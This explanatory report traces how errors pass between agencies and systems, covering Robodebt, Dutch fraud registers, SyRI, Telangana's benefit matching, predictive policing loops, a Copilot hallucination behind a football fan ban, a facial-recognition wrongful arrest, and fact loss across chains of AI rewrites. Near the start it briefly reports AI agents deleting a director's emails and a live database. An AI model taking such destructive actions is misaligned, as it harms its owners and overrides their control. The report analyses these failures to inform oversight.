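AI Digest published the contact-list story because the AI Village is a public experiment. A company that found the same problem in its own systems would have little reason to report it and might worry about its reputation. Reid and colleagues note that the main public collections of AI incidents (the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor) record harms only after they become public. No comparable collection covers the smaller failures that companies find and fix internally.

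Among the cases that did become public, Reid and colleagues mention an agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director and a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database. In both cases, the owner could see the damage and knew which agent had caused it.

An error that crosses an organisational boundary is harder to recognise as an incident. The benefits agency might correct the misread payslip and record a routine amendment. The housing agency might record an unsuccessful application, and the police might record a background check that led to no further action. The woman might know only that she did not get the flat. Someone would have to combine the three sets of records to see that they describe a single failure.

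Even complete logs would not be enough if investigators checked only whether each task was finished, as the antitrust memorandum's high score showed. The small number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare. The databases also cannot be used to calculate how often the errors occur, because nobody counts the handoffs between organisations.

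## Public welfare: errors passed between agencies

Public inquiries and courts can compel several agencies to produce their records, so they can reconstruct a failure that each agency saw only in part. The welfare cases below, from Australia, the Netherlands and India, involved automated decision systems and the officials who relied on them, but no AI agents.

### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

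Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, compared the wages people had reported to it with the wages their employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office.

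The two sets of figures covered different periods. People reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight. Employers reported a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided the annual total equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported, the department invited that person to prove the average wrong. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

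Suppose a claimant earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, or 26,000 dollars in total. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no income. Averaging her wages over all 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars of income while on benefits.

Suppose also that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. With an income of 1,000 dollars, she would be entitled to only 50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in all. A 10% penalty, which the department at first added automatically, brings the demand to 6,435 dollars, although she owes nothing.

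Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she received no benefits then, so the two errors do not cancel out. If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have averaged her wages over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt.

Dates would not have been enough for someone with irregular hours. Under the same invented rules, a person who is on benefits all year and earns nothing one fortnight and 2,000 dollars the next should lose 500 dollars of benefit over the two, but averaging raises the loss to 900 dollars. Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone who alternates between earning nothing and 200 dollars should lose 50 dollars over two fortnights, but with averaging loses nothing.

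*Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024) reports that a pilot found errors in 95% of cases, and that most of them overstated what claimants owed. An expert who advised the public inquiry into the scheme explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The original wage data could be correct. The error arose in the department's calculation, and later recipients had even less information to detect it with.

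| Sender | Recipient | What the sender passed on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation Office | Department of Human Services | Total wages for a period | The fortnights in which the person earned them |
| Department of Human Services | Benefit recipient | A demand for repayment | An explanation of the calculation |
| Department of Human Services | Private debt collectors | An amount to collect | Proof that the person owed it |
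| Department of Social Services | Commonwealth Ombudsman | An assurance that the scheme was lawful | A truthful account of earlier legal advice |

### Claimants had to disprove the figure

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but only to decide which files to review. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, described this earlier practice in an overview included in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more detail.

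Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about fourteen times as many per year as before. The department expected to settle most of them online with little or no work by its staff, and much of the expected saving depended on not investigating them.

Recipients now had to do that work themselves, for jobs they had held up to five years earlier. The department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. The department sent letters to the addresses it had on file, although many people had since moved. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The department averaged the income of those who did not reply.

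Replying could also lead to a false debt. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings for a period. Many confirmed the total because it was correct for the year. Nobody warned them that the department would spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017, the department had used this averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

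Record linkage, the matching of records that seem to concern the same person or organisation, also caused errors. When the software treated two versions of an employer's name as separate employers, it could count the same wages twice. A recipient who saw only the final debt had little chance of noticing the mistake.

### What the debt collectors knew

The Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, describes how the department could pass a debt to a private company if a former recipient did not respond or agree to repay. Official guidelines required collectors to have a reasonable basis for believing that a debt existed, but a collector could hardly judge this without knowing how the department had calculated the amount. When someone disputed a debt, the collector returned the case to the department that had made the error. Some people may not have known they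 could ask for their case to be returned.

The department sent 6,600 letters to the wrong postal addresses or online accounts. As a result, about 5,000 people first heard of their supposed debt from a collector. These cases were among 56,504 that the department had passed to collectors in eight months.

In February 2017 the department recalled all the online scheme's debts from the debt collection companies, which it could do because they worked for it. The benefits agency in the payslip case has no such control over the housing register. Even a full recall could not undo the calls and letters people had already received.

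The department also gave the Senate inquiry changing estimates of the share of debts it passed on. In March 2017 it said about 10% for its debt programme as a whole, and in May about 20%. Later evidence put the share at 42% for debts raised between July 2016 and February 2017. Outsiders could not have used the first two answers to work out how far the errors had spread.

The collectors earned a commission on what they recovered, whereas the tax office paid its own collectors a flat fee. A commission encourages a company to press for payment and gives it little reason to question the debt. Over the life of the scheme, the department referred debts worth 955 million dollars and collectors recovered 97 million of it, according to The New Daily's *Call for debt collectors to pay up as Robodebt fallout grows* (2023). The companies earned 11.6 million dollars.

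The same article describes a man whom a collector pursued for about 17,000 dollars, with six letters and 13 calls. He took his own life about ten weeks after the collector began pursuing him. The government later reduced the debt to zero. Before his death, Centrelink had found that he had a permanent psychiatric disorder, but nobody had noted it on his file, so the collector lacked that information too.

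### An assurance that returned as proof

Officials also passed on a false account of whether the scheme was lawful. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. In early 2017, after widespread reports of wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme.

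The Department of Social Services first provided a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 opinion and said the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited this conclusion as proof whenever journalists, academics or opposition politicians challenged them.

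Anyone following the dispute would have seen a department and an independent watchdog agree. They could have mistaken this for two separate findings, but the watchdog had relied on the department's account. The police analyst in the payslip case makes a similar mistake when two registers contain the same marker.

However, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one Robodebt official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The scheme is therefore better evidence of how a false assurance can gain authority than of how quickly well-meaning agencies would correct one.

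### Why the correction took so long

People could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each of these cases but kept using the method on everyone else, so an error that the software had applied to thousands of people was corrected one case at a time. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

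In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging tax data in this way was not allowed. The Department of Social Services never had the draft completed and did not act on it. The government changed course only after two claimants went to the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, found that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government announced the change in November 2019, almost three years after the errors became national news.

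The government eventually repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of 1.751 billion dollars. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme had raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Both figures include some people who had been overpaid and did owe money, but the department had not properly established how much.

Compensation took even longer. The Royal Commission uncovered evidence that was unavailable when the government settled a class action in 2020. In June 2026, eleven years after the first pilots began, the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share 475 million dollars (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

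The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern handoffs. It called for legal advice on the entire exchange of data between the tax office and Services Australia, the benefits department's successor. It also recommended that Services Australia suspend recovery of a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions. Publication would let one claimant's successful appeal help others with the same problem.

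### The Dutch fraud list and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration kept a register of possible fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It contained entries on about 270,000 people before the administration shut it down in early 2020. In 2022 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the administration 3.7 million euros over the register. Among other failings, it found that some entries were wrong or out of date and that the administration had kept them too long. A person could remain under suspicion long after the original reason no longer applied.

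The register overlapped with a separate failure, the childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded large repayments from them, sometimes only because a document was missing or they had not paid a small contribution to childcare costs. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Automated risk selection played a part, but so did strict rules and the decisions of officials and judges.

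Some of the harm spread beyond the tax administration. If officials labelled a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, the administration refused to agree to a payment plan or a voluntary debt settlement. A settlement usually needs the cooperation of all major creditors, so this refusal could also prevent a parent from resolving debts to a landlord or an energy company, even if those creditors had not seen the label or did not believe it.

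### SyRI and the limits of the evidence

The Dutch government designed another system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication), to combine records from different organisations and look for signs of fraud involving benefits, taxes and labour law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains how it worked.

Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, agreed on a project and asked the responsible minister to run it. They supplied data from up to 17 broad categories, including work, housing, debts and health insurance. A foundation replaced names and other identifying details with codes and checked the records against a risk model. Each risk indicator added points, and a total above a set threshold counted as a possible match. The foundation then restored the names for these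 matches, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided which ones deserved investigation. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people or companies to the bodies that had requested the project.

Darius and colleagues use SyRI to illustrate how a risk assessment can spread. They write that its signals could pass to other agencies and automated systems, for example at employment services or the tax authorities, and that the receiving authority typically gets only a result such as "high risk", without the data behind it.

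The judgment confirms that the law allowed several organisations to receive reports. The tax administration and the agency responsible for unemployment benefits could receive reports from projects in which they took part. Police and prosecutors could not request a project or supply data for one, but they could obtain reports on request if they needed them for their duties. The rules do not show how often anyone passed a report on. They also concern reports sent to organisations for investigation, not scores fed directly into another automated system.

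The claim about a bare label does not fit SyRI well, because the law required a risk report to include the risk analysis and the relevant data. The participating bodies had specified the model and its indicators in their request, so they should have known more than the housing agency in the payslip case. The law also barred them from using a report as the sole basis for an enforcement decision.

Nobody had to tell people that they were in a report, and they could find out only by asking to see a register. The government kept the risk model secret, even from the court. Someone wrongly selected would therefore have struggled to challenge the reason.

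SyRI also created the conditions for a feedback loop. Participating bodies had to report what their investigations found, and the inspectorate could adjust the model in response. But the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The organisations that brought the case argued that more searches in those districts would uncover more irregularities and reinforce their reputation. The court agreed that the system might make biased connections, such as treating low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The court could not determine whether the safeguards prevented this because it had no access to the model.

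In February 2020, the court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court did not establish how many reports were wrong or how many people they harmed. Civil society groups had challenged the law itself, so they did not have to prove that a particular report was false. The ruling invalidated the rules on SyRI but left in place a separate provision that allows the same public bodies to exchange data.

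### When software joins the wrong records

Two correct records can produce a false result if software wrongly assigns them to the same person. The Indian state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to combine records from many departments and check whether households qualified for benefits such as subsidised food. It matched records by comparing details such as names and addresses.

In 2024 journalists writing for Al Jazeera reported that the system had confused a rickshaw puller with a car owner who had a similar name. Car owners did not qualify for subsidised food, so the rickshaw puller's family lost its entitlement. The transport department's record of the car's owner and the food department's record of the family were both correct, so neither department could have found the mistake by checking only its own records.

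A low rate of false matches can affect many people. Suppose a state checks one million households, of which 2% own a car. The software finds all 20,000 car owners but also links 0.5% of the other households to someone else's car. That produces 4,900 false matches, so about a fifth of the 24,900 households the software identifies as car owners do not own a car.

India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck food cards it had cancelled. By mid-2022, officials had reviewed roughly 205,000 cancellations and found that about 7.5% were wrong. This figure covers cancellations for any reason, so it does not measure how often Samagra Vedika joined the wrong records.

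### What would be different with AI agents

Like the Robodebt software, an AI agent that received only an annual income figure could not work out when the person had been paid, even if it reasoned more carefully about the number. If claimants still had to disprove the agency's estimate, those without old payslips would still be at a disadvantage. A better calculation in one office would also not correct copies of a wrong figure held by debt collectors or other agencies.

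However, an agent could investigate discrepancies, which the older software did not do. For the claimant who earned 26,000 dollars, it could notice that she applied for benefits just as her job ended, and ask her employer for the dates. The department's officers made similar checks before Robodebt, but they could review only about 20,000 files a year. Agents might make such checks affordable in every case.

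The agency would still have to give its agent access to the right records, require it to check them and accept the result even when it reduced the expected savings. The Salesforce-led experiments on agents with private documents suggest that agents do not reliably recheck another agent's factual claim unless prompted. The Australian department already had staff who knew how to investigate a discrepancy, but it designed the scheme to avoid using them.

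Agents could also make it harder to correct errors in bulk. Robodebt used the same basic method for everyone, so Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) could identify the disputed debts by a common feature, the use of averaged tax data without evidence of how regularly the person was paid. An agent that interpreted each file separately might make fewer mistakes, but make them for many different reasons. A court ruling on one mistake would then be less likely to apply to the rest, and the agency might have to reopen every file to find the people it owed money.

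Claimants might use their own AI agents to find payslips, check calculations and write appeals. This could make the burden of proof easier to meet for people who have the necessary records and can give an agent access to them. It would help less if an employer had closed or the agency refused to explain its calculation.

These possibilities remain largely untested in public welfare. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues described a plausible future in which agencies and citizens both use agents, but based their analysis on experience with simpler systems. The Australian, Dutch and Indian cases provide no error rates for agents. A useful trial would have to measure how often agents wrongly reduce or refuse a benefit, and how often they notice and correct another agency's mistake before the claimant loses money.

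## Policing: predictions and false matches passed between agencies

Errors in police work can spread in two ways. Police use crime records to decide where to patrol, and those patrols add to the records, so an imbalance in the records can sustain itself. Police also pass their findings to other forces, councils and courts, which may act on them without seeing the evidence. In all the cases below, people rather than AI agents passed the results from one step to the next.

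### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. The officers find crime mostly in the places they visit, and their reports go back into the records. Return links like this let an error keep circulating in a network. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory for processes in which each outcome changes the odds of the next.

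The urn contains one ball for every recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. In the simplest version, nobody records crime in the other district that day.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime and start with one ball each. The officer has a one in two chance of going to A. If she finds a crime there, A has two of the three balls and a two in three chance of the next visit. A second crime in A raises the chance to three in four, and a third to four in five. The records now place 80% of crime in A, although the districts have equal crime. The first three recorded crimes all come from the same district half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the police chose districts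 by tossing a coin.

In the long run, A's share of the records settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With more records at the start, that value depends less on chance and more on the initial split. Suppose the police begin with 60 records from A and 40 from B, send out 100 patrols a day in those proportions, and find a crime on one patrol in ten. The table shows the average result.

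| Day | Patrols in A and B | New records in A and B | Total records in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60 and 40 |
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 66 and 44 |
| 2 | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 72 and 48 |
| 3 | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | 78 and 52 |

A's share stays at 60%, so on average the loop does not make the original bias larger. But it produces more and more records that seem to confirm the bias, so a police chief, or another agency that reads the records, would become more confident in a false figure.

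The bias itself can grow when crime rates differ. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should receive about 52% of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it will eventually receive all of them. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records and the police never delete any, the average growth rates imply that B's share will be only about 56% after nearly 20,000 patrols. The drift is faster if the software uses only recent records, because the older, more balanced ones drop out.

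### How to correct the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that patrols discover. The police would keep each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example with 60 and 40 records, they would keep 40% of the six crimes found in A and 60% of the four found in B, or 2.4 from each. Because both districts gain the same number of records, A's share falls from 60% to about 52% over 100 days.

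In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. A force that doesn't want to discard records can instead give each discovery less weight the more often officers patrol the district. Either method changes only the data that go into the software, so a force could use it without the vendor's help.

The correction allows for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. If they stop more people per visit in A, the extra arrests will still look like extra crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime does not follow actual crime. An agency that received another force's arrest records without its patrol records could not apply the correction.

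### From Oakland to Los Angeles

The model built on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used a program called PredPol to look for drug crime. PredPol assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. Lum and Isaac combined Oakland's police records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The program repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

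The police records were a poor guide to drug use. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609, while another, chosen at random, had 7. Yet estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first district, so it should have received 61% of the patrols divided between the two. When Ensign and colleagues put these figures into their urn model and used only crimes discovered by patrols, the first district ended up with all the patrols.

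Reports from residents reduce the problem because they can come from places the police do not visit. If these reports have the same weight as patrol discoveries, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 66% of patrols in the long run, which is still too many but much closer to 61% than to 100%. The calculation assumes residents everywhere report crime equally reliably. In separate simulations of PredPol itself, the predictions remained unstable even with many resident reports, but filtering the patrol data brought them close to the right level.

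*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, describes a trial in Los Angeles that found no sign of the expected bias. Officers received patrol maps from either an algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random each day. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

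The trial and the simulation are compatible. The analysts in Los Angeles worked from the same crime records as the algorithm, so any bias in those records could have affected both. The forecasts there also concerned burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, whereas police discover most drug offences themselves. The feedback loop should be weakest for crimes that police record without having to discover them on patrol.

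Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, the kind Ensign and colleagues modelled.

### The football match that never took place

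In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, in which the police and other bodies advise on events, had recommended excluding them. West Midlands Police told the group in a written report that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

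*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by England's chief inspector of police forces, draws on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. One interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable later confirmed that Copilot was the source. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), a report by members of Parliament, adds that some of the force's main claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

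The two investigations make it possible to match each police statement with the group's decisions.

| Date in 2025 | What the police provided | Accuracy | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing | Broadly accurate | Its chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude away fans |
| 10 October | Letter to the chair | Exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam, partly on the basis of an AI search | Had the letter before it decided |
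| 16 October | Spoken briefing | Did not repeat the letter's errors | Advised the ban |
| 24 October | Written report | At least eight errors, including the invented match | Reconsidered the ban, which stayed in place |

The police first included the invented match eight days after the group advised the ban, so it did not persuade the group to give that advice. It may have helped to keep the ban in place, since the chair described the meeting on 24 October as a completely fresh look at the issue. The IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, said in August 2026 that the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but that can be true only of the decision to keep it.

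The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more. Some were in the letter of 10 October, and events in Amsterdam were the "tipping point" in the force's own assessment. But the police also had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's view of the Maccabi fans. No one can tell whether the group would have advised a ban without the AI searches.

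Ordinary misunderstandings also distorted the evidence. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers in Amsterdam. West Midlands Police recorded about 2,000 after a video call with the commanders, and the report of 24 October gave 5,000. The commanders remembered mentioning 5,000 officers on the call, but when discussing a match in Paris. The chief constable later called the figure a "professional assumption". The account of an attack on a Maccabi supporter, whom someone had thrown into a canal in Amsterdam, changed too. The letter of 10 October mentioned people thrown into the river, and the report of 24 October said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public in. No one could establish what the Dutch had said, because nobody had recorded the call and a British officer had disposed of his handwritten notes.

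### When the recipient asks for more evidence

The advisory group put its questions to the police, the organisation whose judgement was in doubt, and the force answered with more detailed claims, many of them wrong. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for giving the police a chance to "further harden their evidence" instead of testing it against public accounts of what had happened in Amsterdam. A request for more evidence is a weak check when the sender can choose what to supply. In the payslip case, the housing agent would need to ask for the payslip itself, because the benefits agent could easily write a longer justification for the same marker.

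Other bodies also relied on the force's account. The elected police commissioner for the West Midlands reviewed information about Amsterdam and raised no concerns with the committee in November. On 1 December he said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although in the same hearing he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

The chief constable first told the committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping", then that it came from a Google search. He corrected this in January 2026. According to the committee, staff had used Copilot without authorisation, and colleagues who knew about it had not told him before his second appearance. The IOPC is investigating him and four others, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the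 briefings. The allegations remain unproven.

This case involved a single AI tool, Copilot. One person used it for a search, and others passed the result through the force and on to the council. The force's intelligence unit could have checked the material, but some of it never went through that unit.

### From a fake ID to an arrest warrant

Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after police linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile) traces the error through two neighbouring police departments.

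A woman had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case. They ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of pictures collected from the internet. It returned a possible suspect who resembled Lipps, and West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo police.

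The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run a search on the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained the mistake at a press conference (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026) and pointed out that a fake ID need not show the person who uses it. The software may therefore have been right. If the fraudster put a photo of Lipps on the ID, Clearview correctly identified the person in the photo, and the police still arrested the wrong woman.

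Confidence in the match grew after the handoff. West Fargo decided it lacked the evidence to charge anyone in its own case. A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). He reportedly told the court that her face, body type and hairstyle appeared to match, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. The Fargo police did not contact her before her arrest. On 1 July a judge signed a nationwide warrant, and officers arrested her in Tennessee two weeks later.

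Lipps spent the first three months in a Tennessee jail. The facial match may not explain all of that time, because the authorities there were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department when someone was in custody on its warrant. Lipps's lawyers say officials in North Dakota received an email about her arrest on the day it happened.

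After her transfer to North Dakota, her defence produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The authorities dropped the charges on 23 December and released her the next day. By then she had lost her home and car, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Zibolski learned in March 2026, almost three months after Lipps's release, that West Fargo had searched for the wrong picture. Fargo police then sent the surveillance photos to a state centre with trained staff, which suggested other possible suspects. The dismissal left prosecutors free to refile the charges, and in March the police still described the case as open. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s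 $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit.

### Why human checks failed

The detective's comparison was less independent of Clearview's match than it seemed. Clearview had selected Lipps because she resembled the photo on the ID, and a fraudster has good reason to use a photo that looks like the fraudster. An innocent person found this way may well resemble the woman in the video too.

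The resemblance proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one adult in ten million looks enough like the person who was in the bank to convince a detective. Among 260 million American adults, that would be 26 people, at least 25 of them innocent. A search of billions of photos is good at finding these people, so a second look at the same face adds little evidence, like a copied fraud flag. It cannot show which of them was in the bank. Bank or travel records can, because the software did not use them to choose the suspect.

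Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, can weaken the check further. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin tested a related effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged whether the faces matched. These volunteers shifted their ratings towards the earlier judgement. The effect was about the same whether they believed the judgement came from a computer or a person, so a detective might accept a colleague's mistaken match as easily as a computer's.

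Comparing unfamiliar faces is also hard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces that a passport system had selected. The participants made errors in more than half of the cases involving adults. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better. A short reminder to be careful is unlikely to raise accuracy by that much.

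A witness can give a face match the same false support. Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 after facial recognition software suggested her as a suspect and the robbery victim picked her photo from a line-up. A line-up is a fair test when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance. If software chose the suspect because she resembles the offender, she is likely to resemble the offender more than the others in the line-up do. In a 2024 settlement over another wrongful arrest, Detroit agreed to stop arresting people solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly followed one.

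The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Woodruff and Lipps among the people American police have wrongly arrested after such matches. The list shows that the problem recurs, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police have made or how many wrongful arrests never became public.

Fargo has since banned the use of face matches from other police departments because, Zibolski said, his force did not know how West Fargo ran or supervised its system. The ban ends that handoff, but a detective who receives a match from the state centre could still mistake resemblance for independent evidence.

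### Police reports drafted by AI

Language models also help write the documents that police pass to prosecutors and courts. Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report for the officer to edit. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that Draft One did not shorten the time officers spent writing.

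When police in Heber City, Utah, tried out report-writing software in late 2025, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. That mistake was easy to catch. It would be far more dangerous if the software wrote "I did" when someone had said "I didn't". A prosecutor would read the sentence as the officer's own recollection, and an officer who later used the report to refresh her memory might repeat the error in court. Her testimony would then agree with the report because both came from the same draft.

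Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer can then see what the officer changed. The recording is still the better check, because a draft the officer approved without changes may be wrong.

Draft One prepares text for one officer and does not pass results to other agents. An agent that searched several forces' databases would take over the copying and comparing that people did in Birmingham and Fargo. It could repeat their mistakes in many more cases, but it could also check where every match came from if the records showed it. In Fargo, a note stating which photo West Fargo had searched for might have exposed the mistake before the detective asked for a warrant.

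## News, search and reference works: errors copied between AI systems

The council in Birmingham and the detectives in Fargo knew which police force had sent them information. On the open web, an AI system can copy another company's mistake even when the two companies have no contract and exchange no messages.

Suppose an AI-written travel guide gives 1931 as the year a town's bridge opened, when the right year is 1913. The error could spread like this:

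1. The publisher puts the guide online, and a search engine indexes it.
2. A tourist asks another company's AI assistant about the bridge. The assistant searches the web, finds the guide and answers "1931", with a link.
3. A local hotel pastes the answer into its website and leaves out the link.
4. The search engine indexes the hotel's page. The next assistant that looks up the bridge finds two websites that agree.

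The hotel's page repeats a conclusion without the evidence behind it, as happens in an information cascade. If the publisher later corrects the guide, the publisher has no list of the people and systems that copied the date.

People created such loops before AI assistants existed. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. *The New Yorker* reported in 2014 that British newspapers had since used the name, and that the Wikipedia article then cited one of those newspapers as its source.

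### What repeated rewriting does to an article

Some publishers use language models to rewrite existing news articles, so a claim may pass through several models before an assistant finds it. Hammond and colleagues tested how repeated rewriting affects factual accuracy, using 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article several times in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

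The score does not distinguish missing facts from changed ones, although a rewrite that changes the year the bridge opened misleads readers and one that drops it only leaves them uninformed. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and an instruction to be funny encourages changes.

Newer work suggests that deletion is the more common problem. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Flash only to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. They sent a 195-word article about library renovations through 100 chains of 100 steps each and tracked 26 details. On average, fewer than nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words, but the model rarely put anything else in place of what it cut.

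The town's name survived in every chain, whereas vote counts survived in 30%. Most quotations and percentages disappeared within a few steps, and half of the hedges were gone after one. In the original article, a councilman argued that the budget was "likely to increase". Without the hedge and his name, one opponent's forecast can look like an established fact. Asking the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader did not restore the lost details. Readers rated text that had been through the chains as more credible and polished than the original, although they remembered fewer facts.

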